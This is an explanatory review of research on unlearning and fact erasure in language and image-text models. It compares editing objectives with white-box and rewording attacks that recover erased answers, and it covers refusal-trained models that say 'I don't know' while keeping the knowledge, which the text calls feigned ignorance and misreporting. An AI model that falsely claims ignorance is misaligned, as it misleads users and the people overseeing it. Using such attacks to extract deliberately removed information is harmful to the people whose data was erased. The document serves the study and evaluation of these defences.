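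In this table, fact erasure defends better than the empty response against every attack and does no more damage on any measure, so it is the better choice for any positive λ.

This comparison also avoids a problem in the earlier study, which scored fact erasure and "dummy" with different forms of the rewrite score. The image study reports only one form, the percentage by which the original answer's probability fell, which was 95.6% for fact erasure and 96.5% for the empty response. Both objectives suppressed the answer about equally at the final layer, but Head Projection recovered more than twice as many answers after the empty response as after fact erasure.

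The editing method may be part of the reason. On GPT-J, Head Projection recovered 36.8% of answers after a "dummy" edit with ROME and 78.9% after constrained fine-tuning towards the same string. The second figure is close to the 77.7% on LLaVA, where the edits were also a form of fine-tuning. The string may also matter, but the image study gives both "I don't know" and "dummy" as examples without specifying which produced these results.

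The results for altered questions are unreliable. Another table in the same paper, which splits the attacks by difficulty, gives the hardest altered questions a success rate of 34.3% against the empty response instead of 79.3%, and 46.3% against fact erasure instead of 39.0%. If those figures are right, the empty response was the better defence against altered questions. The two tables also differ on how error injection affects accuracy on other pictures. One lists a loss of 6.8 points and the other lists −6.8, which would mean that accuracy improved. The case for fact erasure on LLaVA therefore rests mainly on the attacks that read the middle layers and those that alter only the picture, where the tables match.

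### Whether larger models are easier to protect

Patil and colleagues also applied fact erasure to the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Head Projection and the attack that alters both picture and question each recovered fewer answers from it than from the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that increasing model size could make erasure more robust.

Two models are not much evidence that fact erasure improves with model size. The edits were in layer 7 of the smaller model and layer 9 of the larger one, so size was not the only difference. The test covered only fact erasure, and the empty-response objective might not improve with size in the same way.

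In the earlier results on text, larger models were less vulnerable to one attack and more vulnerable to another. After fact erasure with ROME, Head Projection recovered 35.6% of answers from GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), 22.2% from GPT-J (6 billion) and 15.9% from Llama-2 (7 billion), while Input Rephrasing recovered 6.1%, 22.8% and 51.4% respectively. A better model may be harder to read through the logit lens and also better at identifying differently worded questions as equivalent. But these models differ in much more than size, so the results don't isolate the effect of size.

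### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

These studies test each objective at roughly one strength per model and editing method. A stronger edit usually protects better against recovery attacks but damages unrelated facts more, so we can't tell from a single result whether an objective is better or its edit was just stronger. A fairer test would run each objective at several strengths and compare attack success at equal damage to unrelated facts.

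Even when every method uses the same training settings, the choice of settings can determine which method does best. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two unlearning methods on LLaVA-1.5 at two learning rates, which control the size of each training step. RMU alters the model's hidden states on the forget set, while KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained examples. RMU was clearly better at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to have no effect, but KL Min was better by a wide margin at 0.00005. They recommend tuning each method separately and testing it on examples not used in training.

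Of nine methods tuned in this way, gradient difference ranked first on LLaVA-1.5, training on "I don't know" ranked second and gradient ascent alone ranked eighth. Gradient ascent lowered the model's scores on forgotten and retained material by similar amounts. On free-text questions about pictures, the model scored 7.7 on the forgotten concepts and 7.0 on the retained ones after gradient ascent, compared with 3.3 and 33.9 after training on "I don't know".

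This seems to conflict with UnLOK-VQA, where fact erasure did much better than an empty response. But Chew and colleagues erased whole sets of concepts instead of single facts, and they scored the model's answers without trying to extract anything from its layers. Their ranking also rewards improvement on retained material, where "I don't know" training raised the score from 13.3 to 33.9. After that training, the model still scored 60.8 on multiple-choice questions about the concepts it was meant to forget, compared with 74.9 before.

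A comparison that includes badly damaged models can favour the wrong objective, so a limit on acceptable damage matters as much as tuning. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) compared 234 unlearned models from the LLaVA family with models retrained only on the retained data. When accuracy on retained examples was at least 70%, lower accuracy on the forget set usually meant a closer match to the retrained model's accuracy on both sets. Below 70%, this relationship no longer held and the ranking of the methods reversed.

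Damage can also vary by topic, which an average does not show. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, a model trained to answer "No idea" refused or produced repetitive text for 4.2% of questions on topics close to the forgotten ones. The rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions related to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

The data and code need checking too. Khan and colleagues found that MMBench, a common set of questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions. If a researcher splits the rows at random, about half of the questions in the forget set also appear in the retain set, so the model is trained to both forget and remember them. Two realistic coding errors also spoiled the experiment without stopping training or producing a warning.

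A fair comparison requires attacks that are equally strong against every objective. In the 2023 study, Head Projection used the same five layers of GPT-J regardless of which objective produced the edit. If one objective moved the traces of an answer from layer 18 to layer 14, the attack would miss them and the objective would look safer than it was. An attacker with the weights could try other layers, so the layers should be selected separately for each objective, using facts that are excluded from the final score.

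## Removing the answer from intermediate layers and from paraphrased questions

Fact erasure and the replacement objectives compute their loss from the model's final output on one wording of the prompt. An attacker with the weights can therefore look for the answer in the middle layers, and an attacker without them can reword the question. In 2023, Patil and colleagues designed two objectives that act on the middle layers and one that uses paraphrases in training.

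### How an answer survives in the middle layers

Each layer adds to a running total, so the final logit of "Spain" is roughly the sum of all the layers' contributions. Suppose the layers up to layer 20 put "Spain" 6 points ahead of its nearest rival, and the remaining layers lower it by 9 points relative to that rival. "Spain" ends up 3 points behind. The fact-erasure loss is then as low as if no layer had ever favoured "Spain", so it doesn't favour either solution, but the logit lens at layer 20 would reveal the answer when only the later layers suppress it.

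An experiment in *TULIP* shows that a middle layer can already hold the complete answer. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all the TOFU authors, and another copy, the oracle, on all but the authors to be forgotten. The oracle predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the missing authors, presumably because many tokens are easy to guess from the words before them. In an insertion test like that of Lee, Kim and Jo, the researchers then replaced one of the oracle's hidden states with the other model's from the same layer, and accuracy rose to 100%. The oracle had never learned these facts, so the inserted state must have contained the answer. The earliest layer at which the replacement worked varied widely between inputs.

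### Two losses for the middle layers

Both defences use the logit lens to get a probability distribution D at each of several chosen layers. The head-projection defence, named after the attack it counters, pushes the answer out of the k most likely tokens. It minimises

L_HP = mean of max(0, D(a) − Dₖ + m) over the chosen layers

where D(a) is the probability of the answer, Dₖ is the k-th highest probability in that layer, and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the answer is at least m below the k-th token.

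The maximum-entropy defence flattens the whole distribution. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and training maximises

H = mean of −Σᵢ D(i) log D(i) over the chosen layers

The table shows the optimum of each loss for a layer with a vocabulary of five tokens, where k is 3 and m is 5 percentage points. We assume that head projection leaves the relative odds of the other tokens unchanged.

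| Token | Before | Head projection | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 50% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Portugal | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Italy | 15% | 26.25% | 20% |
| France | 10% | 17.5% | 20% |
| piano | 5% | 8.75% | 20% |

The head-projection loss starts at 0.50 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40. It reaches zero when "Spain" is at 12.5%, exactly 5 points below "France", which is then the third most likely token. An attacker who takes the top three tokens misses the answer, but one who takes the top four gets it.

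The answer doesn't appear in the entropy formula. The derivative of entropy with respect to the logit of token i is −D(i)(log D(i) + H), so training lowers the logit of every token whose probability is above exp(−H) and raises the rest. H starts at 1.33, so the threshold starts at 26%, and only "Spain" is above it. A few guesses would almost never include the answer if the distribution were flat over 50,000 tokens, but a flat distribution over five tokens hides little.

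### Results on text

ROME finds its new value by gradient descent, so it can use either of these losses in place of fact erasure. In GPT-J, the edit was in layer 6 as before, and the losses covered layers 8, 9 and 16 to 28. These are the results on CounterFact with 20 candidates per attack.

| Objective | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Input Rephrasing | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
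|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| Head-projection defence | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% | 6.4 points |
| Maximum entropy | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |

Both defences nearly stopped the Head Projection attack and did less damage than fact erasure. But the head-projection defence barely helped against Probability Delta, which looks for tokens whose probability changes sharply between layers, probably because the loss limits only the answer's rank within each layer. The probability of "Spain" could rise from 0.1% to 3% between two layers while the token stayed outside the top k in both. Probabilities can't change as much between layers when the distributions are nearly flat.

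Neither defence helped against paraphrases. Their success rates were about 5 points higher than fact erasure's, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce with 587 facts. If an attacker can only send prompts, the "dummy" edit protects about as well as maximum entropy and does less damage.

The white-box results may also overstate how well the defences work, because the losses covered every layer that the two attacks read. The losses left out layers 10 to 15, and Patil and colleagues report no attack on those layers.

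The gains varied considerably across models, datasets and editing methods. Each cell below gives the success rate of Head Projection, then that of Probability Delta.

| Setting | Fact erasure | Head-projection defence | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact, MEMIT | 39.2% / 46.2% | 19.4% / 38.3% | 34.2% / 39.0% |
| GPT-J, zsRE, ROME | 41.4% / 43.8% | 31.3% / 56.8% | 2.9% / 2.4% |
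| GPT-J, zsRE, MEMIT | 42.5% / 42.1% | 53.5% / 72.5% | 39.9% / 38.1% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact, ROME | 35.6% / 40.9% | 6.3% / 41.4% | 6.3% / 41.4% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact, MEMIT | 55.6% / 41.7% | 21.0% / 41.3% | 21.9% / 61.3% |
| Llama-2, CounterFact, ROME | 15.9% / 26.0% | 3.4% / 4.7% | 3.1% / 4.6% |

On GPT-J and CounterFact, maximum entropy lowered the success of Head Projection by 20 points with ROME but only 5 with MEMIT. With MEMIT, paraphrases recovered 50.8% of the answers after maximum-entropy edits and 34.1% after fact erasure. Weaker edits may explain part of this, since maximum-entropy edits on CounterFact left about 3.6% of the answer's original probability with MEMIT and 0.3% with ROME.

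Maximum entropy also gave no protection against the Probability Delta attack on GPT2-XL. The two defences have identical white-box results with ROME on that model, to two decimal places, so one set of results may be a copying error.

With constrained fine-tuning, both defences failed to train and left GPT-J nearly unchanged, with rewrite scores of 0.2 for head projection and 0.0 for maximum entropy. These runs don't show how well either defence would work with fine-tuning. Patil and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the limit on weight changes was loose enough to allow erasure, since constrained fine-tuning reached a rewrite score of 95.9 with fact erasure.

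### Results on images

In the 2025 image-and-text study, Patil and colleagues managed to train with both losses using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning. They also tested fact erasure with rewordings of the question added to the training.

| Measure | Fact erasure | Fact erasure with rewordings | Head-projection defence | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head Projection | 30.0% | 15.9% | 3.6% | 18.5% |
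| Probability Delta | 29.6% | 19.5% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Altered picture | 32.0% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 30.4% |
| Altered question | 39.0% | 23.7% | 10.1% | 40.2% |
| Altered picture and question | 45.5% | 32.2% | 15.7% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy lost on random examples | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |
| Accuracy lost on other questions | 0.8 points | 0.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.7 points |
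| Accuracy lost on other pictures | 5.9 points | 6.6 points | 0.7 points | 12.0 points |

The head-projection defence worked best against every attack, including the prompt-changing attacks it had failed against on GPT-J. It reduced accuracy on random examples more than fact erasure did. For the attack that alters both the picture and the question, a developer would prefer fact erasure only if they valued one point of that accuracy as much as a reduction of nearly 10 points in attack success.

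Maximum entropy did much worse here than on GPT-J. Its edit was weaker than head projection's at the final layer, with a rewrite score of 88.3 compared with 99.9, yet it damaged accuracy on neighbouring pictures far more. Accuracy fell by 18 points on the pictures most similar to the original and by 6 on the less similar ones. Because maximum entropy flattens the whole distribution instead of targeting one answer, its effect may spread more easily to similar inputs.

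The ranking could also depend on tuning. Patil and colleagues left the head-projection defence out of their comparison of model sizes because it is more sensitive to its settings. The location of the edit also mattered. When they used the same loss to edit the projector, which converts image features into inputs for the language model, the attack on both picture and question succeeded 57.3% of the time instead of 15.7%.

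### Choosing the layer for each answer

Both defences act on the same layers for every fact, although the layer at which an answer is complete varies. *TULIP* chooses a layer separately for each token of each answer. It uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which that token stays the most likely one, then minimises

L_TULIP = mean of cos²(h, w) over the forget set

where h is the normalised hidden state at that layer and w is the answer token's row in the output matrix W. The loss is lowest when the two vectors are at right angles, which gives the token a logit of zero under the logit lens. Because the cosine is squared, pushing the logit far below zero also increases the loss, so the method avoids making the answer conspicuously unlikely at that layer. Another term keeps the hidden states for the retain set close to their original values at every layer.

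*TULIP* reached a forget quality of 0.89 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forgetting 5% of TOFU, compared with 0.54 for LUNAR and 0.24 for NPO. But LUNAR did better on a 3-billion-parameter model forgetting 10%, scoring 0.37 to *TULIP*'s 0.16. Because *TULIP* relies on the logit lens, it may choose the wrong layer for an answer that the lens doesn't reveal.

Reisizadeh and colleagues read the model's layers with trained decoders, which are stronger than the logit lens. Their method, PARS, trains the decoders to extract answers from several layers while training the model to make them fail. A decoder could still answer the question about Elton John's stag party after NPO, but after PARS it produced "2 Silicon Valley techies". They also found that decoders able to generate free text could recover much of the erased information after RMU, which had looked robust when tested with a simple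 linear classifier. A defence that stops one method of reading the layers may therefore fail against a better one.

### Training on paraphrases

The paraphrase defence applies fact erasure to several wordings of the prompt at once. In 2023, Patil and colleagues added five paraphrases, written by the same model that wrote the attacker's paraphrases. The defence worked only if the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases.

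Adding paraphrased prompts to fact erasure made the Input Rephrasing attack more successful in all seven combinations of model, dataset and editing method that used ROME or MEMIT. With ROME on GPT-J and CounterFact, the attack recovered 29.3% of the answers when paraphrases were added, compared with 22.8% after fact erasure on the original prompt alone. With ROME on GPT-J, the paraphrases also raised the success rate of the Head Projection attack from 22.2% to 56.4%.

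One possible reason is that ROME writes a single new value for the subject, which now has to suppress the answer after six prompts instead of one. The edits were often weaker as a result. On Llama-2, the rewrite score fell from 98.5 to 68.2.

More aggressive edits made the attack less successful, but accuracy then fell by 27.8 points on neighbouring facts and 4.7 on random ones. The results for constrained fine-tuning suggest that resistance to paraphrases does not have to cause this much damage. In those runs, fact erasure alone lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.0 points, and paraphrases recovered 29.1% of the answers. Adding paraphrases to the training reduced recovery to 13.1% with no further damage, so the damage in these runs came from the fine-tuning and not from the paraphrases.

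The defence also worked on LLaVA, again with fine-tuning as the editing method. The training used only the easiest rewordings, which put an unrelated sentence before the question. In the breakdown by difficulty, attack success fell from 35.3% to 11.2% on these and from 36.7% to 18.6% on true paraphrases. On the hardest questions, which open by telling the model that it has vast knowledge, attack success fell from 39.0% to 23.7% in the main results and from 46.3% to 26.2% in the breakdown. Like the training examples, the hardest questions add text at the start, so the drop on true paraphrases is better evidence that the defence generalises.

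Training on altered pictures was less useful. It helped only when the attacker altered pictures in the same way.

The two studies differ in their models, questions and types of paraphrase, so we can't be sure why the defence failed in one and worked in the other. The editing method is the most plausible explanation, because the defence also worked on GPT-J when the researchers switched to fine-tuning. A direct test would apply ROME and LoRA to the same facts with the same paraphrases.

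### Shortcuts in model editing

There is independent evidence that methods such as MEMIT generalise poorly. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods learn shortcuts. The methods look for the smallest change at the subject's last token that produces the new answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that this links the subject directly to the answer and makes little use of the words in between.

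The researchers tested nine methods on two models by negating the questions. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model still completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. Even when the edit itself used a negated sentence, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the model gave the negated answer to the ordinary prompt 81.5% of the time.

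In another test, the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT's success rate dropped from 93.4% on ordinary prompts to 37.3% on this test. So the edit can take effect where it shouldn't, as with negated prompts, and have no effect on a different question about the same fact. This second failure would help explain why a reworded question can recover an erased answer. It would also explain why training on a few paraphrases doesn't help, if the model only learns another shortcut from each one.

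Liu and colleagues conclude that the whole approach may be unsound, which is a stronger claim than their results support. On one of their four datasets, Llama-3-8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts. Language models tend to handle negation badly even without editing. Some failures may also come from accumulated damage, because the researchers made 2,000 edits to each model. They studied edits that insert a new answer, and erasure might behave differently.

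### Raising entropy on forgotten answers

Later work applied the idea of maximum entropy to the model's output. In ME+GD, Yuan and colleagues train the model to be as uncertain as possible about every token of a forgotten question and its answer. With a vocabulary of K tokens, the loss is

L_ME = mean of (log K − H) over the tokens of the forget set

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction for that token. An ordinary retain loss (the "GD") protects other knowledge. The model they want to imitate is one with random weights, which knows nothing about the forget set. Unlike a retrained model, it has predictable behaviour, and unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this one can't fall below zero.

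On the facts about real people, ME+GD scored 0.93 for forgetting and 0.49 for utility on other people, and the model still answered 49% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 51% before. The refusal method, IDK+AP, scored slightly higher for utility but lower for forgetting and much lower on TriviaQA. These scores don't measure whether the middle layers still contain the facts.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* argues that flattening the whole vocabulary is unnecessary. Its method, PALU, changes only the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase and only the K tokens that the original model considers most likely at each position. It minimises

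L_local = (1/K) Σᵢ (vᵢ − c)²

where the sum runs over those K tokens, vᵢ is the logit of token i and c is the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

In the earlier four-token example, the logits for "Spain", "Portugal", "piano" and "dummy" are 5, 3, 0 and −1, which average 1.75. If K is 2, training moves the logits for "Spain" and "Portugal" to that average, and each token ends up with a probability of 44.7%. An attacker with two guesses would still find the answer. In practice the researchers set K to 5,000, and 20 guesses among 5,000 equally likely tokens would include the answer 0.4% of the time. An attacker with the weights can see exact probabilities, though, so even a slightly higher probability for "Spain" could reveal the answer.

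When Llama-2 was trained to forget 5% of TOFU, PALU scored 0.71 for forget quality and 0.62 for general performance, compared with 0.63 and 0.59 for NPO. With K set to 1, general performance fell almost to zero. A completely uniform target was also too strict, and pulling the logits towards their average gave a better balance.

PALU doesn't train the later tokens of a long phrase, so someone who knows the start of a phone number might get the model to complete it. It can also make forgotten answers less likely than they would be in a retrained model. The researchers tried to tell forgotten examples from unseen ones by their likelihood, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and lower values mean the forgotten ones are less likely. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.14 after PALU and 0.36 after retraining, a gap that might reveal what the developer had removed.

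### Lowering entropy against repeated sampling

Scholten and colleagues do the opposite and make the model more certain when it answers questions about forgotten facts. They add two terms to an existing unlearning loss, such as NPO:

L = L_NPO + λ_f · H_forget − λ_r · H_retain

where H_forget and H_retain are the average entropies on the two sets and both weights are positive. NPO makes the right answer unlikely, the second term makes the model give nearly the same reply every time, and the third keeps its other answers varied.

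Raising and lowering entropy can both protect against repeated sampling, because the risk is greatest when a few plausible answers share the probability. Suppose the erased answer is "Spain", and after erasure "Portugal" has 60% and "Spain" and "Italy" have 20% each. Twenty samples would include "Spain" 98.8% of the time. That chance falls to 1% if training lowers the entropy until "Portugal" has 99.9% and the other two have 0.05% each, and to 0.4% if it raises the entropy until 5,000 tokens are equally likely.

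Lowering entropy is safe only if the most likely answer is wrong. If it is the erased answer, "Spain", the model will leak it almost every time. Even when the erasure works, "Spain" may remain the second most likely answer, and an attacker who can read the probabilities would find it. The user also gets a wrong answer that looks more reliable because the model keeps repeating it.

In tests on TOFU with the small model Phi-1.5, the variation in leakage scores across repeated answers approached zero as λ_f increased. Word overlap under greedy decoding was almost the same as with NPO alone (0.20 versus 0.22), so the benefit was mainly preventing occasional leaks. The retain term kept answers to unrelated questions varied, and general performance changed little.

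Scholten and colleagues also switch to greedy decoding when the model's average confidence in an answer exceeds a threshold. Like a refusal threshold, this rule offers no protection once someone has the weights.

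## When "I don't know" hides knowledge instead of removing it

Refusal targets have an obvious appeal for users. Yang and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to a small Llama model and asked what the parents of Hina Ameen, an invented author, did for a living. Her father is an estate agent and her mother a doctor. After DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals, it replied "I'm not sure." After gradient difference it produced a string of symbols, and after SimNPO it gave her father's job as doctor and her mother's as locksmith. Only the refusal is both readable and free of invented facts, and it also shows the user that the model won't supply an answer.

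Invented answers can also be dangerous. When Gu and colleagues asked an unlearned model about Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of its cardiovascular risks, the model made up a description of the drug.

A refusal is weak evidence that a fact is gone. A model can learn to reply "I don't know" while keeping everything it needs to answer. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge. Researchers look for it by asking in a format that doesn't allow a refusal, or by questioning the model again after it refuses.

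### Questions the model can't refuse

In May 2026, Gu and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology that might be relevant to weapons. The model's answer is whichever option it assigns the highest probability, so it can't refuse. A model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%.

They also asked roughly 1,200 free-text questions and counted the refusals with a program that searches for phrases such as "I don't know". To check the program, they had GPT-4.1-mini judge 4,000 replies. By its judgments, the program found 91% of the refusals, and 88% of the replies it flagged were refusals.

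IDK+AP, which trains on refusals while protecting retained answers, produced many refusals on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, but multiple-choice accuracy stayed high. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 70.7% after training and 71.1% before, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. It didn't refuse much either: the refusal rate rose from 5.9% to 15.0%. (A table attributes these results to Llama-3-8B, while the accompanying text names Qwen3-8B.)

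Part of the problem may be that another language model wrote the training questions from biomedical texts, so they may not match the test questions. That could explain why Llama-3-8B rarely refused. It explains Zephyr's results less well, because Zephyr often refused the test material and could still pick the right options.

Chen and colleagues, whose method has separate losses for forgetting and refusing, tested this more directly. They removed the forgetting loss and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with the rest of the method. In free text, the model's refusals still scored 4.1 out of 5 for quality. But when it had to choose among four answers and could not refuse, it picked the right one 50% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a model trained with both losses.

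The reverse experiment weakens the idea that the forgetting loss removes the knowledge while the refusal loss only teaches the model how to respond. When the researchers kept the forgetting loss and removed the refusal loss, forced-choice accuracy was 58%, close to the untreated model's 62% on the ordinary multiple-choice test. The forgetting loss did little without the refusal loss, so the two seem to depend on each other in a way the paper doesn't explain.

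A forced choice can also show whether training has pushed the right answer suspiciously low in the ranking, a concern raised by the method's very low scores on the ordinary multiple-choice test. With refusals disallowed, the full method ranked the right answer first, second, third and last in 16%, 30%, 30% and 24% of cases. An attacker who always picked the second option would be right 30% of the time, slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. One who discarded the top-ranked option and guessed among the other three would be right 28% of the time. The ranking therefore reveals very little about the right answer, although the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 120 questions.

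### Scrambling the activations before teaching the refusal

If refusal training alone leaves the knowledge in place, a developer could remove the knowledge first and then teach the model to refuse. Gu and colleagues tried this with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a middle layer to produce meaningless hidden states on forgotten text. RMU draws a random vector u at the start and minimises

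L_RMU = mean of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

where h is the hidden state at the chosen layer and c is a positive constant. A retain loss protects other text.

Suppose hidden states are two-dimensional, u is (0.6, −0.8) and c is 5. Every token of forgotten text then has the target (3, −4), whether the text is about Seville or Turin. If training reached that target exactly, the hidden states at that layer would carry no information about which city the text described.

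Real training doesn't reach the target exactly, and decoders have recovered a good deal of information from models treated with RMU. But RMU works well on multiple-choice questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.6% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give.

In Gu and colleagues' test, a model treated with RMU refused only 1.4% of the free-text questions, slightly fewer than the untreated model. Refusal training after RMU raised the refusal rate to 63.4%.

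They then questioned the model again about each refusal: "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model had to reply yes or no. A yes, or another refusal, counted as keeping to the refusal. The model refused and then kept to its refusal on 26.2% of all the questions, so the share of refusals that held was

26.17 / 63.41 ≈ 41%

IDK+AP looks even weaker on Llama-3-8B by the same calculation. Only 35% of its refusals held, so the model still refused just 5.3% of all questions after one follow-up question. The untreated model refused 5.6%, so the follow-up cancelled the whole effect of the refusal training.

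This test measures whether the model maintains its refusal, not whether it leaks the answer, since a yes or no can't reveal the answer. After RMU, a model that reverses its refusal probably has little knowledge left to reveal and is misreporting what it can answer.

The wording of the follow-up question may also have been unfair to refusal training. In the paper's examples, the refusals used in IDK+AP training begin with phrases such as "I cannot provide information". Such a refusal doesn't imply that the model lacks the answer, so it is consistent with a later "no" when the model is asked if it is sure it doesn't know. The scoring may also have erred in refusal training's favor. As the paper describes it, the program that detects refusals counts a bare "No." as one, so it might have scored some withdrawn refusals as kept. Repeating the original question as the follow-up would avoid both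 problems.

### Training towards a refusal state

To avoid tying refusals to particular phrasings, Gu and colleagues designed ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), which trains the hidden states instead of the words. It uses the RMU loss with a different target:

L_ReVa = mean of ‖h − c·r‖² over the tokens of the forget set

The vector r comes from 20 questions the model can't answer, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has in his brain. The researchers run these through a model already treated with RMU and average the hidden states just before the reply begins. They then train one MLP matrix in layer 18 to move the representation of forgotten text towards that average.

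These are the results on Zephyr. BLUR is a variant of RMU that gives more attention to the retain set.

| Training | Refused at first | Refused and kept to it | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

ReVa produced about as many refusals as refusal training, and far more of its refusals held up. It also harmed instruction following less. The model's instruction-following score was 99% before unlearning, 95% after ReVa and 87% after refusal training on top of RMU. IDK+AP without RMU lowered it to 27%. ReVa took about 6 minutes of training on two GPUs, compared with 211 minutes for IDK+AP.

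In a longer test with reworded follow-ups, the model refused less often after ReVa as the questioning continued. The refusal rate fell by about a fifth each round, from 64% in the first to 52%, 41%, 32% and then 25% in the fifth, with no sign of levelling off. A persistent user would therefore get past most of the refusals. Multiple-choice accuracy after RMU and ReVa was 30.6%, so some knowledge may have remained, but not much.

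It is less clear that r represents not knowing. The researchers also gave the model a long instruction to admit uncertainty and never make anything up when they collected r, so the average hidden state may reflect obedience to that instruction as much as a lack of information. Training the hidden states for forgotten text towards r would then teach the model to behave as if someone had told it to say "I don't know", whether or not it knew. Any honesty in its answers would come from RMU having already removed the knowledge.

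Gu and colleagues also tried ReVa without RMU. The model refused only 2.4% of questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 64.7%. They take this as evidence that the knowledge has to be scrambled before the model can learn to refuse. But since neither refusals nor accuracy changed, the training may have been too weak to affect an untreated model. A run with a larger c would help show whether this is the reason.

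### Swapping "I don't know" for a sentence about the weather

Another way to test whether models can detect gaps in their own knowledge is to add a fifth option, "I don't know", to the multiple-choice questions. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often, which might suggest that they could detect these gaps.

Gu and colleagues checked this by replacing the text of the fifth option with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California." A model that chose the option for its meaning should now avoid it. On Llama-3-8B, the model treated with NPO chose the fifth option 71.0% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 71.1% of the time when it was irrelevant. The untreated model chose it 12.1% and 2.4% of the time, respectively, so its choice depended much more on the option's text.

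NPO had apparently taught the model to avoid the first four options, whatever the fifth one was. When the researchers shuffled the options' positions on Zephyr, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random among five options.

The control is easy to run, and it catches an error that would otherwise make some of the most damaged models look the most honest. Its results don't favour ReVa either. In the layer 18 results, the model edited with ReVa chose "I don't know" 3.2% of the time (7.2% in the paper's main table) and the irrelevant sentence 3.5% of the time. The model often refused in free text but hardly ever chose "I don't know" in the multiple-choice test, so whatever it had learned didn't carry over from one format to the other.

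Gu and colleagues tested forgetting only on WMDP-Bio, and they acknowledge that one benchmark may not represent other kinds of unlearning. Removing an area of biology is quite different from removing the fact that Seville is in Spain. They also didn't test whether further training brings the knowledge back, so the results don't show that RMU followed by ReVa removes anything permanently.

### Whether the refusal is honest

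A statement can be honest without being true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with a referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He has all the information he needs to make the right call, but he distrusts it. If he reports his best guess, he is honest because the report matches what he believes happened, but he may still be wrong.

By that standard, a model's "I don't know" is honest only if the model has lost the answer. *Refusal Steering* (2025) has a category for the dishonest case, "feigned ignorance", in which a model claims not to know something well established to avoid the subject. In one of its examples, a model asked to explain evolution replies that it is drawing a blank. A model that has learned to say it doesn't know which country Seville is in, but still picks Spain from a list of four, is doing much the same thing.

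Unlike "I don't know," "I can't share that" gives a rule as the reason for not answering and leaves open whether the model has the answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) similarly distinguishes refusals based on policy from those based on a lack of reliable information. If a developer has only trained the model to withhold a fact, the policy refusal is the accurate one.

The difference between hiding a fact and removing it matters most to the person who asked for the deletion. If they ask a chatbot for their own phone number and it answers "I don't know", they may wrongly conclude that the company has removed the number, even if it is still in the weights.

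"Knowing" is arguably not all or nothing in a language model. The model that gave the wrong year for Elton John's stag party had hidden states from which a decoder could read the right year. If no prompt could get that year out of the model, "I don't know" would fairly describe what the model can do, even though the information is there. That standard is reasonable for ordinary users, but it doesn't help against an attacker who has the weights.

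One workable test counts "I don't know" as honest only if the model does no better than chance when it can't refuse. Chen and colleagues, who tested the Qwen model, ask for roughly this. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) offers a broader measure, the Refusal Index, defined as the correlation between refusing a question and being wrong about it. A masked fact would lower the index, because the model refuses a question it would have answered correctly.

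### Refusals that reveal what the developer erased

In September 2026, *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* reported that an outsider with black-box access can use distinctive refusals to identify which questions a developer erased, even when the answers stay hidden. The researchers recovered an average of 97% of the erased questions after DPO, 94% after NPO and 78% after LUNAR. The models also refused related questions, such as those about the same person's other relationships, which made the erased questions harder to pick out but didn't conceal them.

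Ordinary forgetting scores don't show whether knowledge is hidden or removed. In one set of tests, the replies after NPO shared no words with the erased answers, yet the researchers still recovered the answers to 96% of the questions.

It hardly matters if someone discovers that a developer erased the fact about Seville, but it matters a great deal if the question links a named patient to HIV treatment, because an unusual refusal could confirm the link. When the model still has the answer, "I can't share that" is more accurate than "I don't know", but an outsider can infer from it that there is something to find. A false answer might hide the target better, but it would mislead everyone else.

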